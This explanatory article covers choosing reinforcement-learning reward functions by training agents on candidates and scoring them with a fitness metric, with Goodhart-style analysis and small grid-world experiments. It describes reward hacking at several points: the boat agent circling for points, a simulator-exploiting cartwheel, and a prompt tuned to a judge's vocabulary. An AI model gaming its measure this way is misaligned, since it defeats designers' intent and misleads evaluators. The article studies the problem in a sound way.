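# Selecting reward functions by the performance of policies trained on them

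## How a reward function is chosen by training agents on it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that produces this number, and designers mostly choose it by experiment. They write one, train an agent on it, and watch what the agent does. If they dislike its behaviour, they change the reward function and train again.

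A designer can also choose a reward systematically by writing many candidates, training an agent on each, scoring the trained agents with a separate measure of success, and keeping the reward whose agent scores best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this approach to a distinction researchers drew in 2009 between the reward an agent learns to maximize and the fitness by which its designer judges it. Researchers next automated the tuning of ready-made reward terms, then built systems in which a large language model writes the candidates as short programs.

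### States, actions and rewards

One example task is making a simulated humanoid run. Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments, includes one called *Humanoid*, whose body has a torso, two arms and two legs. Every 0.015 seconds, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation. Here the state is 348 numbers, including the positions and velocities of the body parts and the forces on them. The agent responds with an action, 17 numbers that set the torques at the joints, and the simulator computes how the body moves. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and in practice it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward.

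"More" has to mean more over time, since an agent that grabbed whatever it could at each instant would lunge forward and fall. The usual target is the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps cuts a reward to about 37 per cent of its face value. For the humanoid, 100 steps is a second and a half.

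By default, Gymnasium computes the humanoid's reward at each step as

R = 5 (while the torso is between 1 and 2 metres up) + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of squared actions) − a penalty for hard contacts.

The reward function is mostly a weighted sum of a posture term, a speed term and an effort term. The documentation describes the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. Someone had to choose the values 5 and 0.1, because they can't be derived from that description.

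A reward like this one is dense, meaning it gives feedback at most steps. A sparse reward gives feedback only for rare events, such as one point for crossing a finish line upright.

### Why designers seldom train on success itself

The finish-line reward looks closer to what the designer cares about, but an untrained humanoid jerks its joints more or less at random and falls over, and keeps doing so for a long time. All of these attempts earn zero, so the learner (the training algorithm together with its settings and budget) can't tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. Terms for height and speed give slightly better attempts a higher reward, which the learner can use to improve.

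The added terms can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measure through behaviour that defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course, to encourage it towards the finish. The policy that earned the most reward was to circle forever, hitting the same blocks.

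A lack of feedback is only one reason to train an agent on something other than success. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that an artificial agent's goals should often differ from its designer's because agents have limits. For example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead cannot plan a route to food further away. A small reward for doing things it has not done lately may lead it close enough to find the food, even though the designer has no interest in novelty. They conjectured that this advantage disappears for an agent without limits, which would do best by pursuing the designer's goal directly. If that is right, the best reward depends on the agent as well as the task.

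### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into a search problem. Later papers, *MLREF* (2026) among them, write it with four parts, ⟨E, 𝓡, A, F⟩:

- E is the environment, here the simulated body, the ground and the physics.
- 𝓡 is the space of candidate rewards. It might hold every setting of the weights on speed, posture and effort, or every short program that a language model could write.
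- A is the learner, and A(R) is the policy it produces when it trains on the reward R.
- F is the fitness metric, a formula that gives any trained policy a score.

The problem is then to find

R* = arg max F(A(R)), over all R in 𝓡,

that is, the reward whose trained policy scores highest. Nothing in the formula measures whether R is a sensible description of the task. R matters only through what the learner makes of it.

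In practice F(A(R)) is an estimate, because training involves chance. To score a reward, Singh and colleagues draw an environment at random, run a new agent in it for a fixed lifetime, and compute the fitness of the agent's whole history. They repeat this N times and average the results. They do this for each setting in a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates, and use the best average as the reward's score. Their F includes the agent's early performance, so a reward scores higher if it helps the agent learn quickly. In *MLREF*, F depends only on the trained policy, so learning speed matters only because the training budget is limited.

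The search for R* takes two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop trains one policy on one candidate reward: the learner starts from an untrained network, runs the humanoid through a great many simulated steps, and returns a policy. It optimizes R and nothing else. The outer loop surrounds it:

1. Write a batch of candidate rewards, with different weights or with new terms.
2. Run the inner loop on each of them, with the same learner and the same budget.
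3. Let each trained humanoid run, and compute F, here its forward speed.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest F and write the next batch as variations on it.

After a set number of rounds, the search returns the best candidate it has found. In *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the candidate reward functions after reading the environment's source code and a brief description of the task. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly the search favours high-scoring candidates, increases as the search tries more candidates and keeps fewer of them, so keeping one out of 80 applies more pressure than keeping one out of five.

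Recent systems record the designed reward R and the fitness F separately. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), the instructions to the language model name an "acceptance metric" that guides the search, and the logs record the designed reward under another name. Keeping the two separate is useful because a policy can collect more and more of a badly designed reward while its fitness stays flat.

Selecting rewards by performance departs from the textbook advice that a reward should specify what the designer wants done, not how to do it. Under that advice, a chess program should earn reward for winning but not for taking pieces, because it may otherwise find a way to take pieces and lose the game. Hints about method belong elsewhere, such as in the policy from which training starts. One humanoid reward that Ma and colleagues print nevertheless includes a bonus for a difference between two joint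 readings, meant to encourage the legs to alternate. Presumably nobody wants alternating legs for their own sake, but a search over rewards keeps the bonus if agents trained with it score well and drops it otherwise.

### Intent, fitness metric and reward

People use "the goal" for several things that the method must distinguish. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) point out in *Strong Mitigation* that a reward function can both evaluate behaviour and guide it, and that conventional reinforcement learning uses the same function for both. In the reward design problem, F evaluates behaviour and R guides it. Both are distinct from the intent, U, which is what the designer wants from the agent, whether or not anyone has written it down.

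For the humanoid, let U be fast and safe running, at a pace the machine can hold without damaging itself or knocking someone over. F is forward speed, and R is the weighted sum of speed, posture and effort. This choice of F is close to real practice. Ma and colleagues give their humanoid the task of running as fast as possible, and its fitness function is the change in distance from one step to the next.

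The formal framework separates the reward function R from the fitness function F, but it has no symbol for a gap between F and what the designer wants, U. This may be because Singh and colleagues were thinking about evolution, where reproductive success is not a proxy for some further goal. An engineer's fitness metric, by contrast, is a formula that a person wrote to stand in for what they want. Sorg and colleagues carry the assumption that there is no gap over to engineering when they let an "objective reward function" represent the designer's goals. Ma and colleagues note that a task metric may not fully match human intent, and they give "running in a stable gait" as an example of something hard to specify mathematically.

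A calculation shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose training could produce any of four behaviours, each scored with the default humanoid reward without its penalties for effort and contact. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds, and ends early if the humanoid falls. F is the distance covered divided by 15 seconds.

| Behaviour (invented for illustration) | Total reward | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | F (m/s) |
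|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 15 seconds | 5,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Sprints at 4 m/s, falls after 6 seconds | 4,000 | 982 | 1.6 |
| Runs steadily at 2 m/s | 7,500 | 750 | 2.0 |
| Lurches at 2.4 m/s, always near falling | 8,000 | 800 | 2.4 |

A designer who wants fast and safe running would choose the steady runner, but total reward and fitness both rank the lurching runner first. The discounted return ranks the sprinter first despite its fall, because at γ = 0.99 a fall six seconds away hardly counts. Both reward columns use the same reward function. They differ only in the discount, a setting of the learner, and changing it changes which behaviour the reward favours. The reward function alone therefore does not determine what an agent will do, which is why the formula must include A.

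The outer loop chooses the reward whose trained policy scores highest on F. A reward that leads to the sprint scores 1.6 and loses to one that leads to steady running, so the designer need not have foreseen the trouble with the discount. But a reward that leads to lurching scores 2.4 and beats both. The loop rejects a bad reward when the damage lowers F. When F doesn't measure the damage, the loop selects the worse reward, and testing more candidates gives it more chances to find one.

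### Two tests of a reward

A reward function can describe what the designer wants without producing it in training, or produce it without describing it. The finish-line reward, with a deduction for injuries, describes fast and safe running quite well, but an agent trained on it may learn nothing. Training may work well with the bonus for alternating legs, even though that bonus doesn't describe what anyone wants.

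*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the descriptive test. It scores a reward by how closely its ranking of whole trajectories (recorded runs of behaviour) agrees with the ranking under a known true reward. One reason for this approach is that it needs no training. The other is that a trained policy reveals only the behaviour that the reward ranked near the top, which leaves the ranking of everything else unexamined. The paper's stated aim is to produce aligned reward functions, not ones that can train policies.

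*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) calls the outer loop's training test the "rollout method" and objects that it yields false positives. Many rewards lead to the desired behaviour in a given environment, but few of them match what the user prefers. A humanoid rewarded for speed and one rewarded for approaching a sign at the end of the track would run identically in testing, but behave differently once somebody moved the sign. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the method cannot distinguish a flawed reward from flawed training, so it may also reject a sound reward.

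These criticisms matter most to someone who means to reuse the reward in a new environment or with a new learner. A designer who wants one good policy for one known setting can fairly answer that the reward is only a means of getting that policy. The descriptive test also needs a standard, because its agreement score compares a reward against a true reward that somebody has already written down. Benchmarks supply a true reward, but a designer with only an intent has to write one, and may get it wrong in the same way as F.

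One question is whether choosing rewards by performance removes specification risk, the chance that what gets optimized differs from the intent in a way that matters, or moves that risk from R into F. Another is what repeated selection does to the surviving rewards, which have been shown to work with one learner and under one metric. Mathematics can answer part of this, and in very small simulated worlds researchers can try every reward in 𝓡. In other experiments, they move a selected reward to a new learner, observe experts who design rewards by hand, or compare language-model searches on robot benchmarks at equal budgets. They also study replacing F with a human or model judge that compares the trained policies, and choosing the reward models behind language models by the results of training on them.

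## What the mathematics of selection implies

### What the outer loop can observe

The outer loop ranks candidate rewards only by their scores, F(A(R)). Ma and colleagues include this restriction in their problem definition, which lets the search use F only by submitting a trained policy and getting a score back. The search therefore can't distinguish between two rewards that lead to equal scores, however different their programs are.

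Suppose a reward function for a humanoid runner gives points for speed and posture. A second adds a penalty of 1,000 for touching a person, and a third adds a bonus of 1,000 for touching one. If the simulator contains no people, neither extra term applies. All three functions therefore give the learner identical rewards, and with the same random seed it learns identical policies, which all score 2.0 m/s. The search then chooses among the three functions by its tie-breaking rule, although the choice would matter a great deal to a designer who wants a runner that doesn't knock people over.

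Rewards that produce different behaviour can also tie. One humanoid may land softly while another lands hard enough to wear out its joints. If both cover 30 metres in 15 seconds, both score 2.0.

The search can also discard a reward that describes the intent perfectly. If accurate penalties for near-falls and joint strain lead to the steady run at 2.0 m/s, the search will usually reject that reward in favour of one that leads to lurching at 2.4 m/s. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the accurate reward scores higher in about 8 per cent of single-run comparisons. If the designer averages five runs per candidate, it scores higher in fewer than one in a thousand, so in this case more careful measurement makes the search more likely to pick the wrong reward.

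Let U(π) be the value of a policy π to the designer, on the same scale as F, and suppose F is off by at most ε on every policy the search produces. Then the winner is worth at most 2ε less than the best policy in the batch, because F can overrate the winner by ε and underrate the best policy by ε. The rewards don't appear in this bound, so the designer has to capture the intent in F rather than in R. A careless or bizarre reward only wastes a trial when F is accurate, and even a perfect reward doesn't protect the designer from an inaccurate F.

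### When a metric is safe to select on

An F that never misled the search would have to rank policies as the intent ranks them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea a formal definition. Two measures are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

F(π) < F(π′) and U(π) > U(π′).

If no such pair exists, the measures are unhackable. This definition allows ties, so F can score two policies equally even when U ranks one above the other, as long as F never reverses U's ranking.

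In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A metric that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worth less to the owner. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Here, a metric can safely omit rooms only if together they are worth no more than any single room it counts.

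Few metrics pass this test over a rich set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action. If two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change in the visits raises one total and lowers the other. The result applies to F and U when both are sums of per-step rewards in a finite environment. Distance covered is such a sum, since it adds up the progress made at each step.

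However, the outer loop compares only the n policies it has trained. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any U and any finite set of policies that differ in their visits, some F is unhackable without being trivial or a copy of U's ranking. But the designer usually writes F before the search has produced the policies. Distance is a sound metric for a batch containing one humanoid that stands still and one that runs steadily, but not once a lurching humanoid joins the batch. The number of pairs that F might rank backwards also grows with the size of the batch, from 120 for 16 policies to 79,800 for 400.

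Most of those pairs don't matter to a search that keeps only the winner, because only the top of the ranking needs to be right. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than a baseline policy. By that standard, a lurching winner counts as hacking only if the designer would have done better to keep the policy they had before the search. A search can pass this test and still fall well short of its reported success, so it helps to calculate the shortfall.

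### How much of the winning score is real

Suppose a candidate reward function's score is F = U + E, where U is the true value of the policies it tends to produce and E is error. Let U and E be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, U with variance 1 and E with variance v. Because U has variance 1, all gains below are in standard deviations of true value among the candidates.

1. F is normal with variance 1 + v, so the best of n independent candidates scores m√(1 + v) on average. Here m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.
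2. Among candidates with a given score f, the average true value is f/(1 + v), because U contributes 1 part of the variance in F and error contributes v parts.
3. The winner's expected true value is therefore m/√(1 + v), and its expected error is mv/√(1 + v).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the rule in the second step for language-model rewards. It describes the optimization as divided between the true goal and the noise in proportion to their variances.

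| Candidates, n | m | Measured gain, v = 1 | Real gain, v = 1 | Measured gain, v = 4 | Real gain, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

These batch sizes match one round, one run and all five runs of Eureka's search, although Eureka's later rounds build on earlier winners and so aren't independent draws. With v = 1 and 400 candidates, half of the measured gain of 4.2 is real. With v = 4 the measured gain is larger and the real gain is smaller, so a search with a worse metric appears more successful. In both cases the real gain keeps growing with n. Under these assumptions, the measured gain overstates the real one, but the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice, and the only downside of trying more candidates is the extra computing time.

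Error comes from luck in training and scoring, with variance t, and from a lasting fault in F, with variance l, which recurs every time a policy of that kind is scored. The two need different remedies. Retraining the winner on new random seeds replaces the original luck with new luck that averages zero. If t and l are both 0.5, the winner of 400 scores 4.2 in the search and about 3.1 on retraining, while its true value is 2.1. Retraining reveals the error due to luck but not the remaining gap of about 1, because every retrained humanoid lurches again and F overrates it by the same amount.

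Ma and colleagues train five new policies on each final reward, which removes much of the luck of the search from their reported scores. They score each run by the best of ten saved versions of its policy, so a small selection effect remains, though they score every method this way. A designer who deploys the winning policy without retraining loses only the luck in its scoring, and keeps any luck that made the policy actually better.

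The split between luck and lasting faults also affects how to divide a fixed number of training runs. Suppose the designer has 400 runs and all the error is luck, with t = 1. Trying 400 rewards once each gives a real gain of 2.1, while trying 80 rewards five times each gives 2.2. If all the error is instead a lasting fault of the same size, repetition does not reduce it, and the gains are 2.1 and 1.7.

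### When harder selection stops helping

The shortfall in the normal model is the mildest version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the measure partly selects for noise, as when a team drafts basketball players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds. The table above shows only the regressional effect.

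Suppose the model is changed slightly, so that F is exactly right for 99 per cent of candidates, but in the other 1 per cent the policy triggers a simulator fault that throws the body forward and adds anything from ten to ten thousand standard deviations to its score. If a batch contains any of these faulty candidates, one of them wins, and its true value is on average no better than a random candidate's because the fault is unrelated to quality. The chance that a batch contains at least one is 15 per cent for 16 candidates, 55 per cent for 80 and 98 per cent for 400. The winner's expected true value therefore falls as the designer tries more rewards, from about 1.5 with 16 candidates to 1.1 with 80 and 0.05 with 400.

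Simulators do break in this way. Skalse and colleagues cite an agent that learned to cartwheel in *HalfCheetah*, a standard running task, and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version. They model optimization as keeping only candidates whose score, U + E, exceeds a threshold. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If U and E are independent, E has a well-behaved heavy tail, and U's tail is sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold rises, the average U of the survivors falls back to the average U of all candidates, so extreme selection has no benefit. This happens because an extreme score most likely comes from one extreme component, here the heavy-tailed error E. If the error's tail instead shrinks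 faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and U has no upper limit, the survivors' average U grows without bound.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds an even worse outcome in a similar model. When the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. An online essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concludes that a designer can optimize without restraint when the error is light-tailed but should limit optimization when it is heavy-tailed.

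A metric with a ceiling, such as a success rate between 0 and 1, rules out heavy tails. Selecting on it can still do harm, because the light-tailed guarantee also requires error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which error averages zero at every level of quality, but only candidates of middling quality have any, and theirs is normally distributed. Very high scores then come almost entirely from those candidates when they have large positive errors, and beyond a point harder selection no longer raises the winner's true value.

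Dependence of this kind is probably common. Gao and colleagues measured its effects by using a large reward model, a network that scores text, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, drew n answers from a language model, and kept the answer that the small model scored highest. As n increased, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. A curve they had fitted to results for n up to 1,000 correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall, so they attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the length at which they stop being better.

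Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suggest that the declines in quality Gao and colleagues saw come from dependence between error and quality. A distance metric for a running humanoid is prone to the same problem, since pushing a gait to its limit increases both speed and damage, which the metric doesn't measure.

### The case for selecting by performance

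None of this makes selection worse than writing a reward and training on it unchecked, and selection has three features in its favour.

The requirements for the fitness metric F are looser than those for the reward, because F only has to score finished policies, a few hundred times in all, and never has to guide an untrained agent. It can be a single pass or fail, a slow and expensive test, or a person's verdict on a video. For example, the designer could pass a humanoid only if it covers 30 metres without exceeding a safe load on any joint. That rule is too sparse to train on, but it ranks trained agents well. The method also fits a recommendation from Skalse and colleagues to use learned rewards as aids to finding a policy, which somebody should then validate, and not as specifications to optimize.

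Selection allows a more faithful F, although someone still has to write it, and people sometimes describe this advantage too broadly. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't differentiate the reward, so allowing a non-differentiable F is not a special benefit of selection. If F is a pass-or-fail metric, every candidate in a batch may fail, which can leave the search with no basis for choosing among them. Designers also don't always choose an F that would be hard to train on directly. Eureka's humanoid metric, for example, is dense, and Ma and colleagues train agents on it directly as a baseline.

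A second argument is that a few hundred selections exploit F far less than millions of gradient steps would. Choosing the best of n candidates makes any outcome at most n times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n after best-of-n selection. This bound is 1.8, 3.4 and 5.0 for 16, 80 and 400 candidates. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the distribution much further than best-of-n selection did for the same effect.

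They warn against using the distance to compare methods, however, because a large change in a policy can leave both scores unaffected, while a small one can matter a lot. When they plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead, selection and reinforcement learning looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. So selection may be gentler because it achieves less, and a designer who uses selection to raise F as much as training would shouldn't expect a safer result.

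*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through changes to a model's weights, selection and prompt edits. Wahi shows that if the error in a score has a limited range, the average error can grow by at most that range times √(d/2), where d is the KL divergence. For selection, this bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. It allows 96 per cent of the worst possible growth at n = 16 and all of it at n = 80.

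Wahi also works through an example with five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one is nearly worthless and appears in only 0.5 per cent of draws. Average true value rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, after which Wahi's formula gives 0.63 for n = 16, 0.32 for n = 80 and 0.14 for n = 400. Picking the top scorer from a few hundred draws can therefore be worse than picking at random. Wahi's stand-in for weight training peaks at about the same height and ends at 0.40, but the two end points reflect arbitrary settings and don't show that either method is safer in general. The result depends on how often candidates hit the fault, and a few hundred draws will usually find one that occurs in one candidate in 200.

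The third argument is that the policy never trains on F. An online essay, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives the example of Bob, who needs a French speaker. If Bob asks strangers to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If he first puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation, people who speak no French look it up, and a correct translation is no longer evidence that someone speaks French. Similarly, a humanoid trained on some other reward isn't rewarded for exploiting a flaw in F, so a high score on F is better evidence that it runs well than it would be if the humanoid had trained on F.

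How much passing a test raises the chance that a candidate is good depends on the test and on the starting odds. In the essay's example, 1 per cent of candidates are good, and good ones are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a candidate that passes is only about 2 per cent likely to be good.

R and F also overlap more than they appear to. Anyone asked for a reward that makes a humanoid run fast will include forward speed, which is what F measures. The inner loop then spends millions of steps maximizing something close to F, including its flaws, and the outer loop keeps whichever reward did so most effectively. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, similarly objects that training objectives already contain many partial measures of what the designer wants. Separating R from F protects the policy from a flaw in F only if the rewards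 don't share that flaw. If F counts the distance a fallen humanoid slides along the ground, and no candidate reward gives credit for sliding, training won't produce a policy that slides except by accident.

Showing the scores to whoever writes the rewards weakens the protection further. In Eureka, the language model receives the best reward from the previous round, along with its fitness at several points in training, and writes the next batch to improve on it. Each new reward is therefore written to raise the fitness score, even though the policy isn't trained on that score directly. Repeated rounds also strengthen the selection, because their effects multiply. One batch of 80 makes an outcome at most 80 times as likely. Five rounds of 16, each starting from the last winner, train the same number of policies but can make a particular sequence of winners up to 16⁵ (about a million) times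 as likely. A model that reasons about the scores may find a flaw even faster.

Wahi reports a case from prompt optimization in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task. Wahi recommends keeping detailed evaluation results away from whatever proposes the changes, and reserving a final test not used in the search. For reward search, the final test needs a different metric as well as new seeds, since measuring distance again would repeat the same errors.

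### Treating a written reward as evidence

Selecting by performance treats R as a tool with no meaning of its own. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take nearly the opposite view in *Inverse Reward Design*, treating a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. They ask what a capable agent should infer from a reward written by a designer who makes mistakes, whereas Singh and colleagues assumed a sound fitness function and an agent with limits.

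Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they had in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer with intent U writes the reward R for a training environment M is proportional to

exp(β × the expected U of behaviour trained on R in M),

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule reverses this into a probability for each possible intent, given the reward that the designer wrote. Two possible intents that would have called for the same behaviour in the training environment remain about equally plausible, apart from any prior preference between them. The ambiguity is the one that affected the three humanoid rewards in a world without people, but here the agent takes it into account.

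Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where a robot was meant to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also contained 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that took the reward literally sometimes drove into the lava. A second robot inferred that the reward was consistent with any value for lava, planned for the worst of the plausible values, and reliably avoided lava in the simplest version. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. It still avoided lava when the reward was a function of those measurements, but did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognize only the familiar terrains.

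Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would make their robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and that their method needs a set of possible intents that includes something close to the true one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add that inverse reward design assumes the written reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. They instead study rewards that fail badly there, and their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to it from people's preferences between pairs of recorded runs.

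The central assumption of inverse reward design has to change when a search has selected the reward. The search chose R because its policy scored well on the fitness metric F, so R is evidence about F, and is evidence of the designer's intent only to the extent that F is. The designer did write F with a purpose and a setting in mind, so an agent could apply the same inference to F. If F were distance covered in a simulator without people, the agent would treat it as no guide to how to behave near people, and would slow down around them. This would take a lot of computation, because inverse reward design has to work out what behaviour each alternative reward would have produced, and each alternative fitness metric would require a complete search with hundreds of training runs.

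## Experiments in small worlds where every reward can be tried

A search that needs hundreds of training runs takes a lot of computation for a simulated humanoid but little for an agent on a grid of 36 squares. Singh and colleagues used worlds of this size so that they could train agents on every reward in a list of thousands and compare the best reward with all the others, including those that copied the fitness metric.

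### A reward for drinking

In Hungry-Thirsty, the first of these worlds, walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water. These locations stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps but change between lifetimes. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step, while drinking ends its thirst until it returns, with a 10 per cent chance at each later step. The agent can't eat while thirsty, so it can't just stay beside the food.

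The fitness metric F counts the steps without hunger and gives no credit for water. The agent learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the discounted return of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of these rewards, and this one won:

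| Agent's condition | Reward per step | Points in F |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | 0 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent receives the 1.0 or the 0.5 for eating, which is what F counts. The two negative rewards apply the rest of the time, and they differ by 0.04 a step, which is a penalty for thirst. There is no obvious reason to reward a meal twice as much when thirst returns at the same time. Singh and colleagues left out the two fed conditions when they measured the thirst penalty, because those conditions occur so rarely, and the gap between 1.0 and 0.5 probably had little effect on the scores.

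The comparison rewards were based on F alone, giving one value to fed steps and another to all other steps. Many rewards beat the best of these, and every one that did penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than no penalty.

The thirst penalty probably helps by giving the agent feedback sooner. Q-learning updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state, so the value of eating spreads back from the food one step at a time. The penalty makes drinking improve the agent's reward immediately, so the agent can learn that drinking is worthwhile before the value of eating has spread back to the water.

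Giving ordinary steps a slightly negative reward also encourages exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so any action it has been penalized for looks worse than one it hasn't tried. A reward that is positive for food and zero otherwise can't have this effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why even the best reward of that kind did very poorly.

A large reward for quenched thirst makes the agent perform badly because the agent can collect it without eating. Suppose food and water are five steps apart, moves never fail, and a meal gives a reward of 1. A step spent hungry but not thirsty gives w, and a thirsty step gives nothing. After a drink, the agent has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the food before its thirst returns. If it does, it eats about ten times, so an average trip yields about six meals. The round trip takes about 17 steps, including about four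 spent hungry but not thirsty, and gives about (6 + 4w)/17 per step. Standing beside the water and drinking whenever thirst returns gives about 0.9w per step.

Staying at the water therefore pays more once w exceeds about 0.5. If the food is 15 steps away, a trip yields only about two meals, and staying pays more once w exceeds about 0.1. Singh and colleagues found such agents under some rewards. They were free of thirst far more of the time than agents trained on the winning reward, but ate too seldom to score well. Booth and colleagues later reused this world to test rewards with other learning algorithms.

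### A reward for opening empty boxes

The second world, Boxes, uses the same grid but hides the food in two boxes, each in a corner. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. F counts meals, and the candidate rewards depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes.

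Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards under two conditions. In the constant condition, a closed box always holds food and a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps. In the step condition, a lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and no food appears during the first half, so F stays at zero until then whatever the agent does. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the experiment, give both winning rewards:

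| Agent's condition | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

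In the constant condition, the winning reward function gives the agent a positive reward for opening a box even before it eats. In the step condition, opening a box while hungry gives a reward of −0.01 and any other hungry step gives −0.05, so opening boxes is still the best thing the agent can do. The agent spends 10,000 steps opening empty boxes. When food appears, it has already learned to reach the boxes, and it collects food at a nearly constant rate from then on. An agent trained on the best reward based on F still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

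Engineers already used extra rewards, called shaping rewards, to speed up learning. One well-known form leaves the best policy unchanged and is equivalent to giving the agent better initial estimates, which it gradually overwrites as it learns. The longer paper points out that in the step condition, such a reward would help only if its effect outlasted the 10,000 steps without food. The agent keeps receiving the winning reward for as long as it lives, so this reward changes what the agent pursues as well as how fast it learns.

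The winning reward function also makes the agent run back and forth between the boxes, whereas agents trained on F mostly wait beside one of them. The longer paper argues that running is better in most layouts, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and walking between the boxes takes fewer on average. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, conclude that waiting is best, because a box is more likely than not to close before the agent could reach the other one.

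Counting the steps per meal suggests that whether running between boxes beats waiting at one depends on the layout. If moves never fail, waiting yields a meal about every 12 steps, because opening the box and eating takes two steps and the box takes ten to close. Dabney and Barto put the possible distances between boxes at 5, 7, 10 and 15 steps. At those distances, running yields a meal about every 10, 11, 13 and 17 steps, so it beats waiting only at the two shorter distances, which make up half of the layouts. The search chooses one reward for all layouts by its average score, even if a different reward would do better in many of them.

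### Rewards that compensate for an agent's limits

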